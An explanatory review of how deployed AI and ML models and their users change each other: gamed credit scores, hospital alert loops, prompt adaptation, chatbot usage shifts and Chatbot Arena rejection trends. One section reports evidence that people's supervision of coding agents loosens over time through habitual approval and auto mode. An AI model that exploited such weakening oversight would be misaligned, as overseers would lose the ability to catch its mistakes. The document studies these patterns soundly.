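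The experiment is evidence against the idea that every round of the feedback loop makes hits bigger. The extra plays of mid-ranking titles can enter the next round of training data, which should help a later model find audiences for those titles. The loop would then reinforce variety across the catalogue. Nobody at Netflix set out to produce this effect, and a cruder algorithm could reduce variety instead.

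### When people know the score

Loan applicants try to influence the model, unlike most recommender users. There are real cases similar to this report's earlier example of the lender and Oxford shoes. When officials in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer and qualify for aid.

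That example comes from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which also reports the researchers' own experiment in Kenya. Lenders there use phone apps that turn a customer's calls and texts into a credit score, and at the time 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on such loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built a similar app that paid people according to what it inferred about them. The experiment had 1,557 participants.

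The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks participants used their phones with no incentive to change anything. This gave the researchers a baseline from which to predict traits such as income.
2. In other weeks the app paid for one specific behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Texts were easy to change and calls harder, and incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones.
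3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user was, say, a high earner. Some participants saw only the offer. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

The ordinary formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Participants who didn't know this tended to guess wrong, making fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction. The changes in single behaviours were too noisy to be sure of, but the effect on accuracy was larger. Across all the traits, the formula's typical error rose 23 per cent, from $4.00 while it was secret to $4.93 once people could see it. Participants' incomes and intelligence hadn't changed that week, so the same phone records now corresponded to different traits, which is concept shift.

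Björkegren and colleagues also tested a formula designed to account for gaming. It gives less weight to behaviour that people can easily change, so the penalty for each outgoing text fell from 0.395 to 0.107 US cents. When the formula was public, its error was $4.31, about 8 per cent higher than that of the ordinary formula when kept secret. It fit the baseline data, in which nobody was gaming, slightly less well than the ordinary formula did.

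The results from the last stage rest on only a few hundred person-weeks, and phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with, so even the better formula was often wrong. The app also tested guesses about income, intelligence and phone activity, not loan repayment. The researchers estimate that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th, so a lender with a gameable score would partly select for skill at gaming. The figures are from the April 2020 version of the study, since revised as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

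Scores can also distort the record when nobody games them. If a fraud detector blocks someone from opening an account, the company never finds out whether that person was a fraudster, so its wrong rejections don't show up as errors. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, which examines a real fraud detector, describes it as one of two typical ways a model's decisions bias later data, the other being distribution shift. In an example from De Unánue and Sobrino, the score also changes the outcome. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases by score, the ranking influences which witnesses its staff interview and which evidence they analyse, so a case that starts with a high score may become a strong one because of the attention it received.

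### When people only guess at the score

The wrong guesses in Kenya suggest that secrecy doesn't stop people adapting. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They told people that either an AI or a human would assess them, but not what the assessor was looking for. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when the assessor was an AI.

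In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, researchers advertised two identical jobs for an event planner, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. Applicants described themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 148 applying to the AI averaged 4.41, and the 130 applying to the human averaged 4.02. The researchers couldn't assign applicants strictly at random on Upwork, but later randomised studies found the same pattern. In one of these, people who expected no assessment averaged 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those facing a human and 5.85 for those facing an AI. People seem to present themselves as more analytical to any assessor, with a shift more than twice as large for an AI.

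The effect seems to come from what people believe about AI. The difference between AI and human assessment disappeared when the researchers asked participants to think of reasons why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. Participants who wrote down why an algorithm might value emotion and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people assessed by a human. Telling participants that an AI would screen candidates and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

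This could change who gets the job. In the study with the no-assessment group, participants returned at least four days later, and many faced a different assessor the second time. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. Some people would move above or below any such cutoff between two sessions even with the same assessor, so AI assessment may not account for all of the 27 per cent. Most of the studies also measured how people described their own thinking, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a job interview.

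Job applicants can start presenting themselves differently as soon as they hear that an AI is involved, before the model has made any predictions. Laws in the EU, Illinois and New York City increasingly require employers to tell applicants when they use AI. Retraining the model would not restore the old behaviour, because applicants are responding to their idea of the model, not to the model itself. If the tool learns from applicants who all claim to be analytical, that claim will be less useful for identifying those who are.

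### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Hospital warning systems have a different problem. When one works, its records make it look inaccurate, because treatment prevents the deteriorations it predicted. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 80 of those who will deteriorate. The hospital first runs the model without showing anyone the warnings. It then switches the warnings on, and staff treat every flagged patient, which prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80.

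| | Warnings hidden | Warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Warnings that look correct | 80% | 20% |
| Deteriorations the model flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Total deteriorations | 100 | 40 |

The model has helped to spare 60 patients, yet it now looks much worse on both accuracy measures. In the new records, only 20 per cent of patients with the warning signs deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and its threshold for a warning is a 50 per cent risk, the new model will stop flagging such patients, staff will stop treating them early, and 80 of them will deteriorate again. The next retraining would restore the warnings. The model can alternate between these two versions, like the traffic forecast in the previous section, unless the records show who was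 treated because of a warning and the next model takes that into account.

The opposite error occurs when staff trust the model so much that they record its output as the diagnosis. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients don't have an infection, and the model wrongly flags 90 of them, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. If doctors record all 90 as infected, the next model learns to flag patients like them. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the remaining 810, its false positive rate is 19 per cent, which rises to 27 per cent after one more round. Checking the model against the hospital's own files wouldn't reveal these errors, because the files contain the same mistakes.

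*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this second loop using real intensive-care records from the MIMIC-IV database. When simulated clinicians always adopted the model's label, the false positive rate grew with each update. The paper also tested how changes in clinicians' trust over time affected this growth, and proposed discarding cases with suspect labels before retraining. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of how hospitals run such models, repeats the warning about growing false positives and advises accounting for them when choosing the alarm threshold.

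Some clinical predictions could also cause the outcomes they predict. For example, a model might predict which patients won't benefit from intensive treatment. If doctors withhold the treatment from those patients and they die, the deaths will match the prediction, whether or not the treatment would have saved them. The model would then look accurate, and retraining it on those deaths would reinforce the prediction. A high accuracy score is therefore not a reason for reassurance here, just as the low score in the table was not a reason for alarm.

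Researchers understand how these loops work much better than how often they occur on real wards. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare, although others had reported them in predictive policing. Adam and colleagues' result comes from a simulation in which clinicians trust the model completely, which is an extreme case because real clinicians often overrule software. De Unánue and Sobrino describe a deployed system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Staff contact those patients, and the contact becomes part of the histories on which the next model trains. The predictions therefore affect later training data in a real clinic, but De Unánue and Sobrino don't measure how much this shifts later predictions.

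Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset, medical or otherwise, in which anyone had detected drift caused by a model. The Kenyan experiment did record people changing their behaviour in response to a formula, but the researchers controlled who saw the formula, which isn't possible with a hospital's usual records.

De Unánue and Sobrino would judge such systems by their effects, compared with what the institution did before. In their example, a system for reducing the number of people held in jail before trial led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court services' existing rule did. By that standard, the hospital in the table should keep the model, because deteriorations fell from 100 to 40.

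## How do people change the way they use an AI assistant?

People who use an AI assistant write the model's input themselves, unlike Netflix subscribers. They can reword their requests, give the assistant new kinds of tasks, tell it more about their lives, or stop checking its work. The best causal evidence is about rewording, also called prompt adaptation.

### Old prompts on a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from December 2023 in which 1,893 people each tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture they were shown. They had up to 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20 per cent.

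The researchers assigned people at random to one of three set-ups without telling them which. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and another used its successor, DALL-E 3. A third group also used DALL-E 3, but the language model GPT-4 rewrote their prompts before the image model received them.

Software scored each image by converting it and its target into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so the researchers averaged the scores of ten images per prompt. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, and they more often refined their last prompt instead of starting again.

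The two groups therefore differed in both their model and their prompts. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers ran each group's prompts through both models several weeks later. The table shows the scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

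Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 51 per cent of the total gain, and the prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3 produced the other 49 per cent. These longer prompts helped only when the model could follow them. On DALL-E 2 they brought no clear benefit, as the difference of 0.0020 is well within the range of chance. A team that tested DALL-E 3 only on stored DALL-E 2 prompts would have measured about half of the improvement.

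The even split between the model and the prompts assumes that the model changes first. If the prompts change first, they account for only 12 per cent of the gain and the model for 88. The results differ because 37 per cent of the gain appears only when both change. The new model alone contributes 51 per cent and the new prompts alone 12. The even split suits the usual situation, in which a company upgrades the model and its users then adapt their prompts.

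However, each participant used only one set-up, and none went through an upgrade. The experiment therefore shows that people who start with a better model write different prompts for it. Someone who had used DALL-E 2 for a year might adapt more slowly. The experiment also covers only one pair of image models, both now old, and doesn't show which changes in wording helped.

The group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, so rewriting removed 58 per cent of the gain. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which is a serious fault when the task is to copy a particular picture but might matter less to someone who just wants an attractive one.

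Jahani and colleagues found no clear difference by skill in how much people gained from adapting their prompts, although the weakest performers gained the most from the better model itself.

### Does a better model always draw more effort?

Jahani and colleagues model how much effort a user puts into a prompt. In their model, the quality of the result is 1 − e^(−csx), where c is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. They subtract k for each unit of effort, and the quality minus kx is highest when x = ln(cs/k)/(cs).

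The paper states that this effort rises with capability, but in its formula effort rises only up to a point. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, effort is 3.5 for a weak model with c = 0.2, peaks at 3.7 when c is about 0.27, and falls to 2.3 when c = 1. This is because extra effort does little to improve a weak model's output, while a very good model produces good output without much effort from the user. So the longer prompts for DALL-E 3 don't imply that people will write still longer ones for every later model.

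Users seem to stop spelling out things that a newer model does without being asked. In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) studied Midjourney, an image generator whose users typed their prompts in a public chat channel. Version 4, released in November 2022, followed prompts much more accurately than version 3. Lin sampled 500 people who had written at least 50 prompts in each of four successive versions, and compared each person's last 50 prompts before version 4's release with their first 50 after it.

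The average prompt grew from 19.6 words to 22.9, and the number of informative words jumped as soon as version 4 of the image generator came out. About a third of the extra words were ones like "a" and "the", because people were moving from lists of keywords to ordinary sentences. They also used more colour words and camera terms, which version 4 handled better, and used "realistic" and "detailed" less because its images were realistic and detailed by default.

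The data follow the same people before and after an upgrade, which Jahani and colleagues' experiment did not do. No comparison group stayed on Midjourney version 3, but the change was sudden, so a gradual trend is unlikely to explain it. The sample consists of committed users, and people who gave up on Midjourney may have adapted less.

### Why Midjourney gives a different split

Lin also used the replay method. The study took the last prompt from each of 1,000 creative sessions in version 3 and 1,000 in version 4, paired similar prompts, and ran them all through both versions. GPT-4o described each image in words, and another model turned the descriptions into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Lin then measured how far each change moved an image from the old result towards the new one. New prompts alone moved it 73 per cent of the way, the new version alone 20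 per cent, and the combination accounted for the remaining 7. (The paper's introduction mistakenly credits the 73 per cent to the AI, but its results section credits it to the prompts.)

Prompts seem to matter much more here than in the DALL-E experiment, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Jahani and colleagues measured one kind of quality, how close an image came to a fixed target, while Lin measured how the content of the images changed, whether or not they improved.

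The two prompts in each pair also came from different sessions. If one describes a red robot in a city and the other a blue robot in a forest, swapping them will explain most of the difference between the images, even if nobody has adapted. Lin paired similar prompts to limit this problem, but some of it must remain. Pairing version 3 prompts with other version 3 prompts would show how much. Without that check, the 73 per cent is weak evidence about adaptation, and the changes in each person's vocabulary are better evidence.

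People also adapt during a single task. In one of Lin's examples, a user asks for a picture of a book on a beach, then adds an hourglass, then asks for a small hourglass. Lin fitted a mathematical model of this process to landscape prompts and estimates that people who couldn't react to each result would need about four times as many prompts to reach the same final prompt. But the median session contained only one prompt. Many people accepted the first result or gave up, which participants in the DALL-E experiment were not free to do.

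### A population can change when individuals don't

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4-generation models, from April to September 2024 to see whether their everyday use changed. To find people who were probably new, they excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months. They divided each person's active days into four equal periods and compared the first with the last.

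Individual Copilot users changed their habits very little. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10 per cent, and the share of conversations in which they completed a task rose by 0 to 2 per cent. The number of different purposes they used Copilot for fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, as they settled on the uses they liked.

Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did. In a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day, simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and heavy users already behaved differently from light users in their first days.

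Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in April and write sentences that average 10 words. By September they still average 10, but 1,000 newcomers who average 14 have joined. The overall average is now 12, up 20 per cent, though the original users haven't changed. If the original users had also moved up to 10.8 words, a rise of 8 per cent, the overall average would be 12.4. That is a rise of 24 per cent, three times the rise among the original users.

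Hicke and Tomlinson checked that newcomers were responsible for the change across the population by looking at people who used Copilot on only one to four days. Those who started later already behaved in the newer way, despite having had little time to learn it from Copilot. The average number of messages per conversation rose across the population, even though it fell over time among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

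The newcomers may have learned their habits on other chatbots or from colleagues, or Copilot may have begun to attract people with different jobs. A product's log starts when a person first uses it, so it can't show what they learned before. The Copilot data are good evidence that people learned little *within* Copilot, but they don't show how much people were learning about AI in general. For Microsoft, anything newcomers learned elsewhere would be external shift.

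Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that averages could also hide individual changes that cancel out. If half of the users write longer messages and half write shorter ones, the average can stay the same.

*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens, or pieces of words, to more than 6,000. The paper treats prompt length as a sign of how complex people's tasks are, but programming drove the growth, and the most common kind of request remained short. Coding tools can also add whole files to a prompt, so a user may have typed only one line of a 6,000-token request.

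### How good are the measurements?

The task-completion figures are the least reliable part of the Copilot study. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each conversation had achieved what the user wanted. When two people judged a sample of the conversations, they agreed on only 62 per cent. Their kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. The model agreed with one person on 52 per cent of the sample and with the other on 39 per cent.

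That sample contained an unusually large share of rare cases. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement with the model would be 72 and 81 per cent on a typical mix. They also found that conversations marked incomplete often had no definite task, such as those where someone typed only "Hi". They therefore treat the score as a rough measure of how concrete a request was. Heavy users may have been rated as completing more tasks partly because they ask for more definite things.

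Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of conversations from people who used OpenAI's models free of charge and agreed to share their data. They used conversations from March 2023 to August 2024, mostly with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. Programming made up 14.5 per cent of conversations among WildChat's least active users, compared with 5.1 per cent among Copilot's. Creative writing made up 21.6 per cent and 3.5 per cent respectively. WildChat's mix of purposes and subjects was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users.

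This seems to conflict with *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which found that nearly 95 per cent of WildChat users had only one conversation. But WildChat users can resemble heavy users in what they ask for without coming back often. WildChat also identifies people by a scrambled version of their internet address, so someone who uses it at home and at work may count as two people.

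Collections of conversations with AI assistants still differ after correcting for their mix of topics. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a program to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's words. It was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. When they matched pairs of collections by topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, the program still identified the right collection 75 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Developers who train simulated users on one collection risk copying its quirks and mistaking them for the habits of people in general.

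### Three years of ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues found much larger changes than Hicke and Tomlinson did. They asked 300 people to request their complete ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The analysis covers about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025, a period that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and later models. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and its labels matched human ones about 77 per cent of the time.

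Most of the changes were largest after GPT-4o came out in May 2024:

| Measure | Around or before GPT-4o's release | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of topics per person (Shannon index) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| People who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| Average share of a person's turns that were companion-like | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| People who disclosed personal data | 60–70% | over 90% |
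| Conversations in which the person followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | about 11% | almost 50% |

The Shannon index rises as a person's conversations spread over more topics. If the index uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the change is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six.

Some of the increases may come from how the researchers counted. Suppose one turn in twenty is companion-like, independently of the others. Someone who sends 10 messages a month has a 40 per cent chance of at least one such turn, and someone who sends 24 has a 71 per cent chance. Heavier use alone could produce the rise from 40 to nearly 70 per cent. The share of turns that are companion-like is a better measure, and it also rose, from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent.

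New users may also affect the monthly averages. Participants' histories averaged 714 days, but the analysis covers nearly three years, so many people joined partway through. If each average includes everyone active that month, it mixes changes within individuals with the arrival of new people, even though all 300 histories are complete.

The model's behaviour also changed. The share of ChatGPT's messages that used human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30 to about 60 per cent, while the share of participants' messages that addressed it in a human-like way stayed between 20 and 30 per cent. ChatGPT also began making more suggestions. Participants followed about 43 per cent of its suggestions over the whole period, and even if that rate never changed, they would have followed a greater number as ChatGPT made more. GPT-4o also improved voice conversation, and 35 per cent of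 spoken turns were companion-like, compared with 14 per cent of other turns.

The histories suggest a model-induced shift, in which a more talkative product that made more suggestions led users to behave differently. They can't prove it, because everybody got the new model and many other things changed in those years. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of a large online forum, found that posts about emotional attachment and mental-health support rose steadily from GPT-4o's launch onward. This supports the timing of the shift, although forum posts don't show how common the behaviour was.

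Karnam and colleagues recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson's data cover six months and include many people who used Copilot on only a few days. The findings differ most clearly on the variety of uses, which narrowed for Copilot users and widened for ChatGPT users. Both findings could hold if people settle into a few uses in the first months and add new ones over the following years, particularly when the product gains new abilities. Nobody has yet followed the same group closely enough to check this explanation.

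### Willingness to delegate

People's stated attitudes to AI can change differently from their use of it. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, surveyed people in the US six times over ten months, from late 2024 to mid-2025. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project to track how trust, experience and the kind of task affect people's willingness to delegate work and share information. WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast summary of the findings, reports that both kinds of willingness fell. They fell most for personally meaningful tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

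This contradicts the rising disclosure in the ChatGPT histories less directly than it seems to, because the survey measured what people said they were willing to do, while the histories recorded what a group of heavy users did. The survey's definition of AI, given in IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, also covered Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, so the answers aren't about any one model generation.

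The panel also shrank from 1,007 people to 434. If enthusiasts were more likely to drop out, average willingness would fall even if nobody changed their mind, which is the Copilot problem in reverse. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones would avoid this.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their stated motivation to use it and their positive and negative attitudes towards it all weakened. The sample is small, but it is plausible that people come to rely on a tool more as their feelings about it fade.

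### Why a paid task and everyday use can disagree

The design of the DALL-E experiment encouraged participants to adapt. They had a target to match, saw each result immediately, had to try ten times and could earn three times as much for doing well. Someone who asks an assistant for an email and gets an adequate one has no target to compare it with and little reason to try again, so they may never discover that a different request would have produced a better email.

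In Jahani and colleagues' formula, everyday use is like a higher cost of effort (k). With the same skill and the same model (cs = 0.5), a user has less reason to explore as k rises, and doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the best level of effort from 3.2 to 1.8.

Adaptation may also happen too quickly to show up in a comparison of months. Hicke and Tomlinson cite research on WildChat by Zhu and colleagues, who found that people's ways of expressing themselves form within their first three to five conversations. For a Copilot user with 40 active days, the first quarter covers ten days, so the baseline already includes anything they learned on the first afternoon.

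The studies also compare different things. Jahani and colleagues compared people using different models, and Lin compared the same people before and after a large upgrade. Hicke and Tomlinson compared early and late use of one service without isolating an upgrade. All three results would fit if people adapt quickly to a model that is new to them and then stick with what works. An upgrade could restart this process, sometimes because old prompts stop working. A company could test this explanation by giving the upgrade to randomly chosen everyday users on different dates and tracking each person's prompts before and after.

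### From approving each step to stepping in

People who use AI agents also have to decide how closely to supervise them. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask for permission before each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, its coding agent. It tracked how supervision varied with experience among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, in the period of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models.

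New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For people with at least 750 sessions, the figure is more than 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the report. Users also went from interrupting the agent in about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent.

A rise in both automatic approval and interruption is consistent with a change in how people supervise an agent. Someone who no longer approves each command can't stop a bad one by refusing it, and has to interrupt the agent instead. The number of interruptions alone is therefore a poor measure of trust, because a person might interrupt more after handing over more control.

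Anthropic describes the shift as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have been changing the settings to suit themselves. The Copilot study suggests another explanation, which is that the most frequent users may have been unusually willing to let the agent run from the start. The accounts were at most five months old when Anthropic published the report, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. To show that experience changes people, Anthropic would need to compare these users' later sessions with their first ones.

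In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and Wang (2026) followed 400 code reviewers over seven months, through 11,429 reviews of changes that agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex had proposed to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent.

The rise in approval of agents' changes remained after Yu and Wang controlled for the date, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents had improved. The typical size of the proposed changes stayed the same, and approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which Yu and Wang attribute to a growing queue. They conclude that overworked reviewers were approving out of habit, and that well-judged trust alone doesn't explain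 the pattern. That seems the likelier reading, but reviewers might also have learned which parts of an agent's work need checking. Counting the faults in approved changes would help to show whether they had.

Approval rates alone don't show how carefully users review requests. Anthropic reported in its 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. If 3 per cent of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that manual review can become habitual.

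Supervision can remain tiring even when people approve most requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that the agents reduced developers' workload but were demanding to supervise. Before giving agents more freedom, developers wanted them to be reliable, with clear limits on what they could do, actions that were easy to follow, and a way to undo mistakes.

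Anthropic responded to its users' behaviour by making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Auto mode lets Claude Code carry on without asking for permission at every step, and Anthropic reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. New users on those plans now give the agent, by default, a level of freedom that earlier users had to choose. A later rise in automatic approval would therefore be weak evidence that people had come to trust the agent more, because many of them would never have changed the setting.

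## Do users expect more as AI improves?

Users often complain that an AI assistant has become lazy or "got dumber". Sometimes they are right, because a company can update a model without changing its name. The March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT, for example, behaved differently on several tasks. But people could make the same complaint about a model that hadn't changed if their expectations had risen.

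### What do people compare an answer with?

Richard Oliver developed expectation-confirmation theory in papers from 1977 and 1980. In this theory, people's satisfaction with a product depends on how its performance compares with what they expected. A decent email from a writing assistant pleases someone who expected a clumsy one but disappoints someone who expected a brilliant one. High expectations can also raise satisfaction, because people who expect a product to be good may judge its performance more favourably.

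Adaptation-level theory comes from the psychologist Harry Helson, who once noticed in a red-lit darkroom that the end of his cigarette looked green. The color he saw depended partly on the surrounding light. More generally, Helson thought that people judge a thing against a reference level, which they form from similar things they have experienced. As those other things improve, the same object seems worse. One consequence, which psychologists later called the "hedonic treadmill", is that when people's lives improve, their standards rise too, and they end up about as happy as before.

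The theories differ over which products shape users' expectations. Researchers who apply expectation-confirmation theory to software usually study what people expect of one product, and how using that product changes their expectations. In adaptation-level theory, the reference level comes from the whole category, so a writing assistant could lose its users' approval because they had used better ones. Jakob's law, from the first section, is a similar claim about how users expect websites to work.

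### The acceptance threshold

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for rising standards in the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and get answers from two AI models. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations should have little influence.

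In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, the two answers have qualities q_a and q_b, as the voter perceives them, and the voter has an acceptance threshold r. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below the threshold:

"both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r

Suppose a voter rejects both answers if neither meets a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the voter would give the answers 7 and 4 marks out of ten and the threshold is 6, the first answer wins. If the threshold has risen to 8 a year later, the voter rejects both, but would still prefer the first if forced to choose. A rising threshold can therefore make people reject more answers without changing which they prefer.

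If the two models stay the same, rejections can rise for three reasons. Voters can raise their thresholds. They can also read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. Or the answers can get worse, for example because people ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases, because votes can't distinguish between them. They spend much of their analysis trying to rule out the third.

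### More than a million votes on frozen models

Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of frozen models. Some were dated versions that companies present as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314. The others were open-weight models, whose makers had published fixed parameters. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different versions at different times. For each of the remaining 2,231 pairs, the researchers measured how the votes changed over time.

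Voters chose "both are bad" 17.1 per cent of the time. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen between the two periods, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

At 1.71 points a month, rejections would have risen by about 26 points over the whole period, but the month-by-month estimates show a rise of only 17.8 points, or about 1.2 a month. The higher rate mostly reflects 2024, when people cast 92 per cent of their votes, and many pairs stayed on the site for only a couple of months. Among the few pairs judged for at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month. A long-run rate of just over one point a month therefore seems a safer estimate than the 21 points a year that Chen and colleagues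 give.

When voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model, as judged by overall record, about two-thirds of the time. This share stayed flat during 2024, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless, the share should have moved towards a half, and if only the stronger model in each pair had got worse, it should have fallen. The share did fall during 2023, by as much as 9.4 points, but there were few voters and few models then.

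The models on the site improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet people rejected both answers slightly more often, in 20.6 per cent of all votes on the site in August 2024 compared with 19.4 per cent in May 2023, a pattern Chen and colleagues compare to a treadmill.

The comparison depends partly on where the data stop. The log covers only the first two weeks of August, which had the highest rejection rate of any month. In the second week, traffic rose by nearly 30 per cent and rejections jumped. Excluding that week lowers the main trend from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month.

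### Were the prompts, the models or the website to blame?

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation on different parts of the data to see whether something other than the voters could explain the rise:

| Votes on the same pair of frozen models | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
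| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

People might have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. A language model had labelled every prompt for seven features, such as whether it needed specialist knowledge, using the same criteria for old and new prompts. Adjusting for these labels hardly changed the trend, which was positive in each of the seven most common languages.

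These labels are crude, though. Together with details such as the prompt's length, they explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in votes, and the log contains no text to check them against. Chen and colleagues calculate that to explain the whole rise, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to distort the trend 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones. That figure assumes that even a complete description of the prompts would explain less than 3 per cent of the variation. If a complete description could explain 10 per cent, the unrecorded features would need to be only 2.7 times as strong. People may have started asking for subtler things that the labels miss, but that change would still have to be large to explain the whole rise.

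A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked the length of each model's answers over time. Only eight of the 40 models passed a strict test of stability. Rejections still rose for pairs of these eight models, though more slowly. The test would not have detected a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

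The site's programmers changed the voting page 56 times, including 11 major changes. If a new layout had made users more likely to click "both are bad", rejections should have jumped when the layout appeared. The typical shift in rejections at a major change was 1.6 points, up or down, the same as on dates with no major change nearby. The only two clear shifts were decreases.

### Stricter people or different people?

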